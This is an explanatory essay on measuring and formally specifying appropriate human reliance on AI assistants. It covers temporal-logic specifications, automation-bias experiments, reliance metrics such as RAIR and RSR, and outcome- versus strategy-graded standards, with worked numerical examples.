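# Can appropriate human reliance be written as a checkable property of an AI system?

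## What would it mean to check that people rely on an assistant appropriately?

Appropriate reliance means following an automated system's advice when the advice is good and setting it aside when it is not. The idea comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation, and it now applies to AI assistants, which people consult about medicine, law, programming and their private lives. People over-rely when they follow advice they should not follow, and under-rely when they reject advice they should follow. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the older research, includes an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-relied on its automated navigation. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators under-relied on automated controllers by rejecting them,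 which undermined the benefits.

A developer of a new assistant might therefore want to guarantee that *the user relies on the assistant only when it is likely correct*. An engineer can test this property only once it is stated precisely enough for a machine to decide whether a given design or record of use meets it.

### Trust and reliance

This question is about reliance, the user's act of adopting the assistant's advice or output. Trust is the user's belief or attitude about the assistant. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, describes the opposite case, "reliance without trust", in which people act on a system's output with little or no trust in it.

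People can follow an assistant's advice even when they say they are unlikely to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model, learning the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it contradicted the student's own answer, and 61% of the group switched to the model's answer, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers expected from chance. Yet when these students rated how likely they would be to follow this advisor in a real situation, they gave it an average of 2.5 on a scale of 7. Anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have predicted their behaviour wrongly, although the students gave the rating after the last round of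 feedback, so their opinion when they chose may have been somewhat higher.

A check on reliance therefore has to look at what users do. That is convenient for a machine, because acts can leave a record and attitudes do not. (Some logics do have operators for belief and trust, among them PRTL*, probabilistic rational temporal logic.)

### Specifications, traces and two ways of checking

A specification is a precise statement of a property that a system should have. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) gives the example of a shop's refund desk. No member of staff may decide their own claim, the desk may replace the person assigned to a claim at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection.

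A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system. At the refund desk, for example, a trace might record that Brown claims a refund for a hat, the desk assigns the claim to Eve, and Eve approves it.

In model checking, an algorithm takes a mathematical model of the desk, including its staff, customers, articles and allowed steps, and goes through every course a claim could take before the desk handles any. If one of them ends with Bob approving his own refund, the algorithm returns that course as a counterexample. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the log entry by entry while the desk is open and reports whether a rule holds, fails or is still undecided. The monitor reports a failure once the log shows Bob deciding his own claim. The rule that every claim must end in a decision stays undecided while a claim is waiting for one.

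Leucker and Schallhart (2008) explain in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that model checking covers all executions of a system but requires a suitable model of it. Monitoring covers only the executions that occur, but it works on a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody has described. To check reliance on an assistant, model checking would need a model of both the user and the assistant, while monitoring would need a record of what the user did with the assistant's advice.

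Both methods usually take their specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators over time to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write "always stop at red lights" as

□(red light → stop)

The box, □, means "always" (now and at every later step), the diamond, ◇, means "eventually" (now or at some later step), and the arrow, →, means "if … then". Their rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives becomes □(invoice → ◇ paid). A payment made months later still satisfies this rule, so a monitor can never report a breach, however long the invoice goes unpaid, because payment might still come. If the rule set a deadline, the monitor could report a breach once the deadline passed without payment.

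The operator "with probability at least *q*" belongs to probabilistic temporal logics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists one of these, PCTL, among the languages for stating safety properties of AI agents. The formula P≥0.95(◇ paid) describes a model that assigns probabilities to its steps. It is true in a given state if the probability of eventual payment from that state is at least 0.95. A single log records only whether the company paid in one run, so it can neither confirm nor refute the formula, but many logs can support an estimate of the probability.

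### The user who never relies

With these operators the developer's sentence becomes short:

□(relies → likely correct)

Read aloud: "At every step, if the user relies on the assistant, then its advice is likely correct."

The formula holds at every step of the trace for a user who never follows any advice, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The paper-mill operators would therefore pass the check, and so would an assistant with an interface so off-putting that nobody ever took its advice.

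The requirement needs a second clause against under-reliance: □(likely correct → relies), or "at every step, if the advice is likely correct, then the user relies on it". This clause is not enough alone either, since a user who follows all advice satisfies it. Together, the two clauses require the user to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. "Likely correct" is still a little too crude, because a user who already has a better answer has no reason to switch.

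The second clause matters in practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. The two rates are computed over different sets of cases, but a check with only the first clause would not have counted the missed opportunities, which had the higher rate.

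### What the sentence leaves open

The formula's logical form is now settled, and the remaining difficulty is deciding when "relies" and "likely correct" apply. In the system of Alamdari and colleagues, a separate component called the labelling function reads the conversation so far and determines which basic statements are true at each step. Their proof that the monitor's verdicts are sound assumes that the labelling function makes no mistakes. Labelling reliance is harder than labelling a red light, because somebody must first make five decisions.

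Checking for appropriate reliance requires a definition of relying. A user who first thinks the answer is B, reads advice to choose A and then submits A has clearly relied on the advice. If the user thought A all along, the submission is the same, but the advice may have had no effect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only over cases in which the advice differs from the user's initial answer. That works in a laboratory, where participants can write down an answer before they see any advice. Ordinary chat logs rarely contain an initial answer, and they don't show what the user finally did. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' next messages in 489,283 real exchanges with assistants. About 71% of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation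 were classified as "accepting", which means only that the user continued without a visible check or challenge. Some of those users may have looked the claim up elsewhere or ignored it.

Reliance is even harder to measure when the assistant produces free text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask whether someone who agrees with an assistant's argument but does not follow its recommendation has relied on it. A yes-or-no label doesn't fit that person well, or someone who keeps two sentences of a draft and deletes the rest.

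Judging whether an answer is "correct" requires a ground truth to score it against. Jones and colleagues had one because they wrote two-option questions with known answers. But a long reply from a language model can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, such as whether the user reached their goal. This delays monitoring, because the outcome of career advice, for example, may take weeks to appear.

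What counts as "likely" depends on whose information is used. Jones and colleagues also ran their experiment without telling students the right answers. Those students sided with an assistant whose record was consistently bad 48% of the time, and with one whose record was perfect 38% of the time. Judged by those records, which the researchers knew, the students relied more on the wrong assistant. But the students knew neither record, so many of their choices may have been reasonable given the information they had. Guo and colleagues object for a related reason to the common definition of appropriate reliance, under which people should follow advice when, and only when, it is correct. They object because it doesn't separate what a person could have inferred from what turned out to be true.

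Whether people pass a check can also depend on which questions it uses. In the fourth conversation, on questions that the students had answered confidently, only 35% of those whom the unreliable assistant contradicted gave way. In the fifth, with the same group and the same assistant but a question the students had been unsure about, the figure was the 61% given above. The cases must also include enough bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well even though they are merely complying with it.

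The last decision is how much error to tolerate. If the rule says "always", a single lapse breaks it permanently, and no human user would pass for long. A threshold is more realistic, but checking it requires statistics. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who were right at first and then received wrong advice kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. That estimate would meet a 60% requirement, but the data would not rule out a true rate well below 60%. The simplest temporal logics also cannot express a limit on a rate over a moving window, because they have no arithmetic, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes. And a percentage counts every error equally, whether it concerns a film title or a drug dose. For this reason, Guo and colleagues include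 a scoring rule in their description of a decision task, along with the true state of affairs, the process that generates the cases, the available actions and the information the person has.

With these details filled in, the requirement for a pharmacist's assistant might be that, on questions about drug interactions drawn from last year's enquiries where the pharmacist's initial answer differs from the assistant's advice, the pharmacist submits the advice at most 10% of the time when the reference handbook contradicts it and at least 80% of the time when the handbook confirms it. A program could check this against a set of records. However, this version replaces "likely correct" with "correct according to the handbook", so a developer who wants to judge pharmacists by what they could have known would need to write a different requirement.

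### A requirement on two parties

Even in its precise form, the rule about reliance is an odd requirement for software because half of it constrains the user, whom the developer doesn't control. The rule about red lights, by comparison, constrains the car, which the manufacturer can change. Alamdari and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of inputs to the model and outputs from it, so the user's decision to follow advice is an input, if the log records it at all. Their monitor can reject or replace an output before the user sees it, but it can't control what the user does next.

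Fettke and Reisig argue that outsiders must be able to observe a shop's refund process as it runs, because a proof about the software does not cover the staff, who make mistakes, break rules and sometimes cheat. The problem is milder there than with a public assistant, because a shop can at least train and discipline its employees, while the company behind an assistant has no such relationship with its users.

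Appropriate reliance is a property of a particular kind of user paired with a particular assistant, so the result of a check can change when either one changes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, strong teams tended to under-rely on the AI systems and weak teams tended to over-rely. In the experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students adopted the final answer of an assistant with a perfect record 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had always been wrong. A developer who has established appropriate reliance for hospital doctors would still need to check it separately for patients, and to check both groups again when a new version of the model is released.

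Several research communities hold parts of the relevant knowledge. Specialists in human factors and human–computer interaction run the experiments and have devised the measures, though Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 such studies, found little agreement on which measures to use. Decision theorists contribute a standard of comparison, the choice that a rational person would make with the same information. Researchers in formal methods supply the languages and the checking algorithms, and some have applied them to trust. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) refine an abstract model step by step to verify whether one agent's trust in another fits the other's actual abilities. Much of the recent formal work on language models, however, concerns what AI agents do. The 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed deal with the plans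 and actions of such agents. The review deliberately left out chatbots that do no planning, so it doesn't cover the person who asks a chatbot for advice and then decides alone.

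## How do experiments measure over-reliance and under-reliance?

Psychologists were measuring over-reliance in flight simulators in the 1990s. They called it automation bias and looked for two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Both are over-reliance, since an aid's silence amounts to advice that nothing needs doing.

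### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known of these experiments, which compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each of the 80 students completed eight sessions of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by watching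 the instruments.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Without this comparison, the 41% could have reflected ordinary inattention. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If students had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have stopped improving performance at about 20 failures per 100 events. An experiment needs to report both total accuracy and the errors made when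 the aid failed to show the benefit as well as the automation bias.

Trained pilots also over-relied on a computer. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other fire indicators were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

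Omission and commission errors do not measure under-reliance. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that it announced properly. Some may have rejected the announcement, but others may have pressed the wrong button, and the totals do not distinguish the two cases.

### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See attribute both kinds of reliance error partly to a mismatch between trust and the machine's capabilities. They call trust well calibrated when it matches those capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short.

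Besides calibration, their account includes resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if an assistant improves from 60% to 95% accuracy and the user's trust hardly changes. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. It is low if a pharmacist trusts an assistant equally on common and rare drugs, even though the assistant is much less accurate on the rare ones. The pharmacist's trust could match the assistant's average accuracy exactly and still lead to over-reliance on the assistant for rare drugs and under-reliance on it for common ones.

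Checking calibration requires measuring trust and capability on the same scale, and a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any obvious level of accuracy. One solution is to ask people how often they think the machine is right, as Skitka did after the flight task. The students estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. By this measure they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

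Questionnaires about reliance have a similar weakness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system tended to follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Deliberately wrong advice

The most direct way to observe over-reliance is to give people bad advice and see whether they follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o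 alongside conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

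Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so the trial gives good evidence that the errors caused the loss. It doesn't show how often a physician who reads a wrong recommendation adopts it. The scores average over six cases, only three of which contained errors, so the loss in those three was probably closer to 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which suggests that some never saw the errors. Since every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether good recommendations helped or whether physicians ignored some they should have followed.

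*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

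The 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists may include gains from right suggestions as well as losses from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Dividing the gap this way requires knowing how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

Studies of under-reliance run into the same problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a language model gave after flagging a clinician's notes as incorrect or potentially harmful. The panel rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore rejected at least 150 pieces that the panel rated as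 safe, even if they also rejected all 82 of the others. This looks like under-reliance, and the panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions to be clinically unjustified. But advice can be safe without being better than what the clinician had planned, and the 573 pieces that were partly followed can't be classified as either followed or rejected.

### Initial answer, advice, final answer

Many experiments ask participants for an answer before and after they receive advice, to see whether and how the advice changes it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge and the AI as advisor.

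Asking participants to decide before they see the advice may itself reduce over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions earlier work in which Buçinca and colleagues used this step for that purpose. Experiments that include it may therefore underestimate how much the same people would over-rely on an assistant that gives its answer immediately.

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Researchers label them according to three views of reliance:

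| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | no label | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
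| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | no label | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the user's initial answer. A wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. Every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an assistant agrees, and the user submits "Sydney". This counts as over-reliance, although the user would have made the same mistake without the assistant.

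Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to avoid this. It labels only the four combinations in which either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both, so the Sydney case gets no label. Leaving that case out is reasonable if the assistant's agreement changed nothing, but some users would have looked the answer up if the assistant had not confirmed it, and this view doesn't count the harm the advice did to them. It also leaves out users who switch from one wrong answer to another, which can happen whenever a question has more than two options.

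The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues also proposed in 2023, concerns how technology influences a decision and whether the result is beneficial or detrimental. Its terms are confusing for anyone used to the other two views. A user who gives up a wrong answer for right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although the same behaviour is appropriate under the traditional view. Someone who combined published rates of "over-reliance" without checking the definitions could count successes and failures together.

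### The main formulas

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = decisions in which the final answer matches the advice / all decisions

It is easy to compute, but it includes all the cases in which the user already agreed with the assistant. The switch fraction leaves these out:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the user switches to the advice / all disagreements

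A disagreement here is a decision in which the initial answer differs from the advice. For numerical answers, such as a price or a dose, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far the user moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − initial answer| / |advice − initial answer|

If a user first estimates 40, reads advice of 60 and submits 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who fully adopts it scores 1. The weight is undefined when the initial answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. On a yes/no question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over all disagreements equals the switch fraction.

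None of these three measures takes account of whether the advice was right. The two measures of the appropriateness view do. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user should have switched, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the user should not have:

RAIR = cases with a wrong initial answer, right advice and a right final answer / cases with a wrong initial answer and right advice

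RSR = cases with a right initial answer, wrong advice and a right final answer / cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the original definitions, in which every case adds one or zero to each sum. A program can therefore compute both measures from a table with four columns: initial answer, advice, final answer and ground truth. The switch fraction uses only the first three columns, and the agreement fraction uses only the advice and the final answer.

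RAIR and RSR have to be read together. A user who always follows the advice has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has the reverse. On yes/no questions, a user who switches in 70% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, has an RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. The two add up to 1 for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, however often they switch. A sum above 1 means the user switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

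### One thousand decisions

Suppose a user makes 1,000 yes/no decisions with an assistant's help, and keeps the initial answer whenever the assistant agrees with it.

| Initial answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer matches advice | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| wrong | right | 250 | 175 | 175 |
| right | wrong | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| wrong | wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 |
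| **Total** | | **1,000** | **865** | **835** |

Alone, the user would have been right in 700 cases (70%), and the assistant was right in 850 (85%). With the assistant's advice, the user was right 83.5% of the time, much better than alone but slightly worse than if they had copied the advice every time.

The agreement fraction is 865/1,000, or 86.5%. The user and the assistant disagreed 350 times, and the user switched in 175 + 40 = 215 of those cases, so the switch fraction is 61.4%. RAIR is 175/250 = 0.70, and RSR is 60/100 = 0.60. Their sum is 1.30, which means this user can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. The user switched in 70% of the disagreements where the advice was right and 40% of those where it was wrong.

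The agreement and switch fractions are poor measures of how good these decisions were. A user who made the same number of switches (215) but accepted wrong advice in all 100 possible cases would have been right in 71.5% of decisions. A user who made all 215 switches towards right advice would have been right in 91.5%. Both would have an agreement fraction of 86.5% and a switch fraction of 61.4%.

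Even measures with the same name can disagree. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements, which is neither the traditional calculation nor the one behind RAIR and RSR. For the user above, the three methods give these error rates:

| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | 90/150 = 60% | 75/850 = 8.8% |
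| Appropriateness view (1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR) | 40/100 = 40% | 75/250 = 30% |
| Share of all initial disagreements | 40/350 = 11.4% | 75/350 = 21.4% |

The traditional figure for over-reliance includes the 50 cases in which both were wrong, and the other two figures leave them out. Each row counts the same 75 failures of under-reliance, and only the denominator changes. A developer could honestly report this user's over-reliance as 60%, 40% or 11.4%. Over-reliance is the greater problem in the first two rows, and under-reliance is the greater problem in the last.

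The dominance view adds two odds ratios, and for both, a value below 1 is the better result. The first is detrimental algorithmic aversion, for which Casolin and colleagues give the formula. It divides the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer by the odds of rightly switching, which for this user is (75/925) / (175/825), or about 0.38. The second, automation bias, divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly keeping one's answer, which is (40/960) / (60/940), or about 0.65. This user therefore passes on both.

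The same user fails by another standard. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, notes that Schemmer and colleagues call a pair of RSR and RAIR values appropriate only if it leads to complementary team performance, meaning that the human and the AI together do better than either does alone. The 83.5% in the example is below the 85% that the assistant achieves alone.

### What researchers have measured in practice

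Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The number of studies that used each metric was as follows:

| Metric | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
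| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy where the initial answer differed from the advice | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Accuracy, the most popular metric, does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. More studies reported over-reliance than under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis think the field somewhat overlooks under-reliance. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, and those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI system.

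The two-step protocol is now standard. Of the 22 studies, 20 used it and four, some of which contained several experiments, showed the advice straight away. RAIR and RSR can therefore be calculated in most new experiments, but their values aren't comparable when the tasks and participants differ. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds, solving mazes and choosing medical treatments. An RSR of 0.60 among people with little skill at identifying birds means something different from the same figure among doctors reading scans.

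In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, usually recruited from online crowdwork platforms, and nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI, with output that the researchers had prepared. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms, but people's reactions to staged errors may not carry over to the errors of a real system. The studies also concentrated on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis regard metrics for generative AI as largely unexplored.

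The published formulas for these metrics also need checking before anyone implements them in software. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice. Its formula for RSR has the same expression in both places, so a program that copied it would give every user a perfect score.

### Why one number is not enough

RAIR and RSR can be combined into a single score, such as accuracy over all disagreements, but how users rank on that score depends on the assistant's error rate as well as on how they respond to advice. The user in the example scores (175 + 60)/350, or 67.1%. On the same questions, a more cautious user with an RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.80 would be right in 150 + 80 = 230 of the disagreements, five fewer than the first user. But if the assistant had been right in only 150 of the 350 disagreements, the first user would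 have got 225 right and the cautious user 250, each with the same RAIR and RSR as before.

A combined score also has to weight each kind of mistake. The first user wrongly rejected advice 75 times and wrongly switched to it 40 times. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the wrong rejections did more harm overall. If a wrong switch is three times as harmful, because it leads to a dangerous prescription while a wrong rejection only misses an improvement, the wrong switches did more. The records of the 1,000 decisions cannot show which weighting is correct.

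Keeping the two measures separate avoids these choices but requires enough data for each. RSR uses only the cases in which the user was initially right and the assistant was wrong, here 100 of the 1,000 decisions. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for an RSR of 0.60 runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. With an assistant that was right 99% of the time, at most ten of the 1,000 decisions could count towards RSR, and the estimate would be almost useless. Experimenters get around this by adding bad advice, but people who notice that an assistant is often wrong may treat it differently.

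The requirement for the pharmacist's assistant already takes this form, with separate limits for wrong and right advice. For yes/no questions, the limits are an RSR of at least 0.90 and an RAIR of at least 0.80. The user in the example, with an RSR of 0.60 and an RAIR of 0.70, would meet neither.

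## By what standard is a decision to rely appropriate?

The user who made 1,000 decisions with an assistant's help was right in 83.5% of them, against 85% for the assistant alone, which suggests under-reliance. But the user's error rate was higher for wrong advice (40%) than for right advice (30%), which suggests over-reliance. Training this user to follow the assistant more would lead them to reject right advice less often but accept wrong advice more often.

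Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which might suggest that people ignored too much of its advice, but the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations.

### Outcomes and strategies

The usual rule is that people should follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance, because nobody can grade a decision until the outcome is known. The paper favors strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the AI when its expected performance is better than their own and reject its advice otherwise.

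Their main example is a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of an answer and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. The person over-relied if graded by outcome, but did the right thing if graded by strategy. In another example, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading would require the loan officer to follow the prediction in one case and reject it in the other, although nothing distinguished them.

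Outcome grading still has several advantages. It needs only the recorded answers and the ground truth, not a model of what anyone could have expected. Two analysts with the same table will calculate the same rates, though they may disagree about expectations. Outcomes also matter in themselves, since a patient who receives the wrong dose is harmed even if the doctor's decision was reasonable. All three views of reliance that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 studies grade by outcome. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on AI in New York, does too, and proposes measuring how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

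Over many decisions, luck averages out in total accuracy but not in the error rates, because each error rate counts only cases that turned out a certain way. If the person in Fok and Weld's example has no other information, the best policy is to accept everything the AI recommends. This person will then accept every piece of wrong advice, so their RSR (the share of right initial answers kept against wrong advice) will be 0 even after a million decisions.

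Fok and Weld also object that outcome-graded reliance is a poor guide to performance. They imagine Avery and Blake, who label images with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that reveal when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both follow the AI exactly when it is correct, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but with its help Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. This objection is weaker, because both would also score perfectly under strategy grading. They differ in skill at the task, which a measure of reliance can reasonably leave out.

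The two standards agree whenever the user can check the advice. If an assistant claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, the user can trace it to check the claim, so the expected and actual correctness of the advice are the same. The standards differ for predictions such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested, where nobody can check the advice at the time and the outcome depends partly on chance.

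Strategy grading raises a question that Fok and Weld ask: "Upon what information is that expectation computed?" If it is computed from past accuracy alone, the user should always follow whichever party has the better record, and can never do better than that party. The information could also include the details of the case. For instance, photographers usually leave a camera on automatic exposure, but experienced ones override it in snow. It could also include the advice itself, if the user knows that the AI's positive results are more reliable than its negative ones.

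The law already contains a standard of this kind. According to Williams, the American Bar Association lets lawyers check an AI tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Whether a lawyer meets this standard depends on what they knew beforehand. But Williams also finds that there is barely any evidence on how often these tools fail at particular legal tasks, how serious the failures are and how easily they can be detected, so lawyers would struggle to show that they had such a basis.

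### Comparing the user with a rational one

Guo and colleagues grade strategies by calculation. They treat the initial answer and the advice as two recommendations, and the final answer as a choice between them. They then compare the actual user with an imaginary rational user who knows how often each recommendation is right in each kind of case and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff is the decision's score, which in the example is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average payoff equals accuracy.

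The rational user needs some information with which to tell cases apart. Suppose the assistant displays its confidence as high or low, and nothing else distinguishes one disagreement from another. The 350 disagreements in the example might divide as follows:

| Confidence shown | Disagreements | Advice right | Initial answer right | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 220 | 210 | 10 | follow the advice |
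| low | 130 | 40 | 90 | keep the initial answer |

A rational user would be right in 210 + 90 = 300 of the disagreements, and in the 600 cases where the user and the assistant agreed on the right answer. That makes 900 out of 1,000. Guo and colleagues' definitions then give these values:

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | payoff from always following the advice or always keeping the initial answer, whichever is better | 0.85 |
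| Rational benchmark | payoff of the rational user, who decides case by case | 0.90 |
| Appropriate reliance level | share of disagreements in which the rational user takes the advice | 220/350 = 62.9% |
| Actual reliance level | the actual user's switch fraction | 61.4% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | best possible payoff for someone who takes the advice exactly as often as the actual user | 0.8955 |
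| Actual payoff | accuracy of the actual user | 0.835 |

The mis-reliant benchmark is the highest total of right answers for someone who must take the advice 215 times but may choose when. The best choice is to take it in 215 of the 220 high-confidence cases. Keeping the initial answer in the other five lowers the total by about 4.5, from 900 to about 895.5.

This benchmark lets Guo and colleagues divide the user's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from taking the advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from taking it in the wrong cases. They express both as fractions of the available gain, which is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 0.05:

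reliance loss = (0.90 − 0.8955) / 0.05 ≈ 0.09

discrimination loss = (0.8955 − 0.835) / 0.05 ≈ 1.21

The losses add up to 1.30. A total of 1 would mean the user did no better than the baseline, so this user did worse than someone who simply copied the advice.

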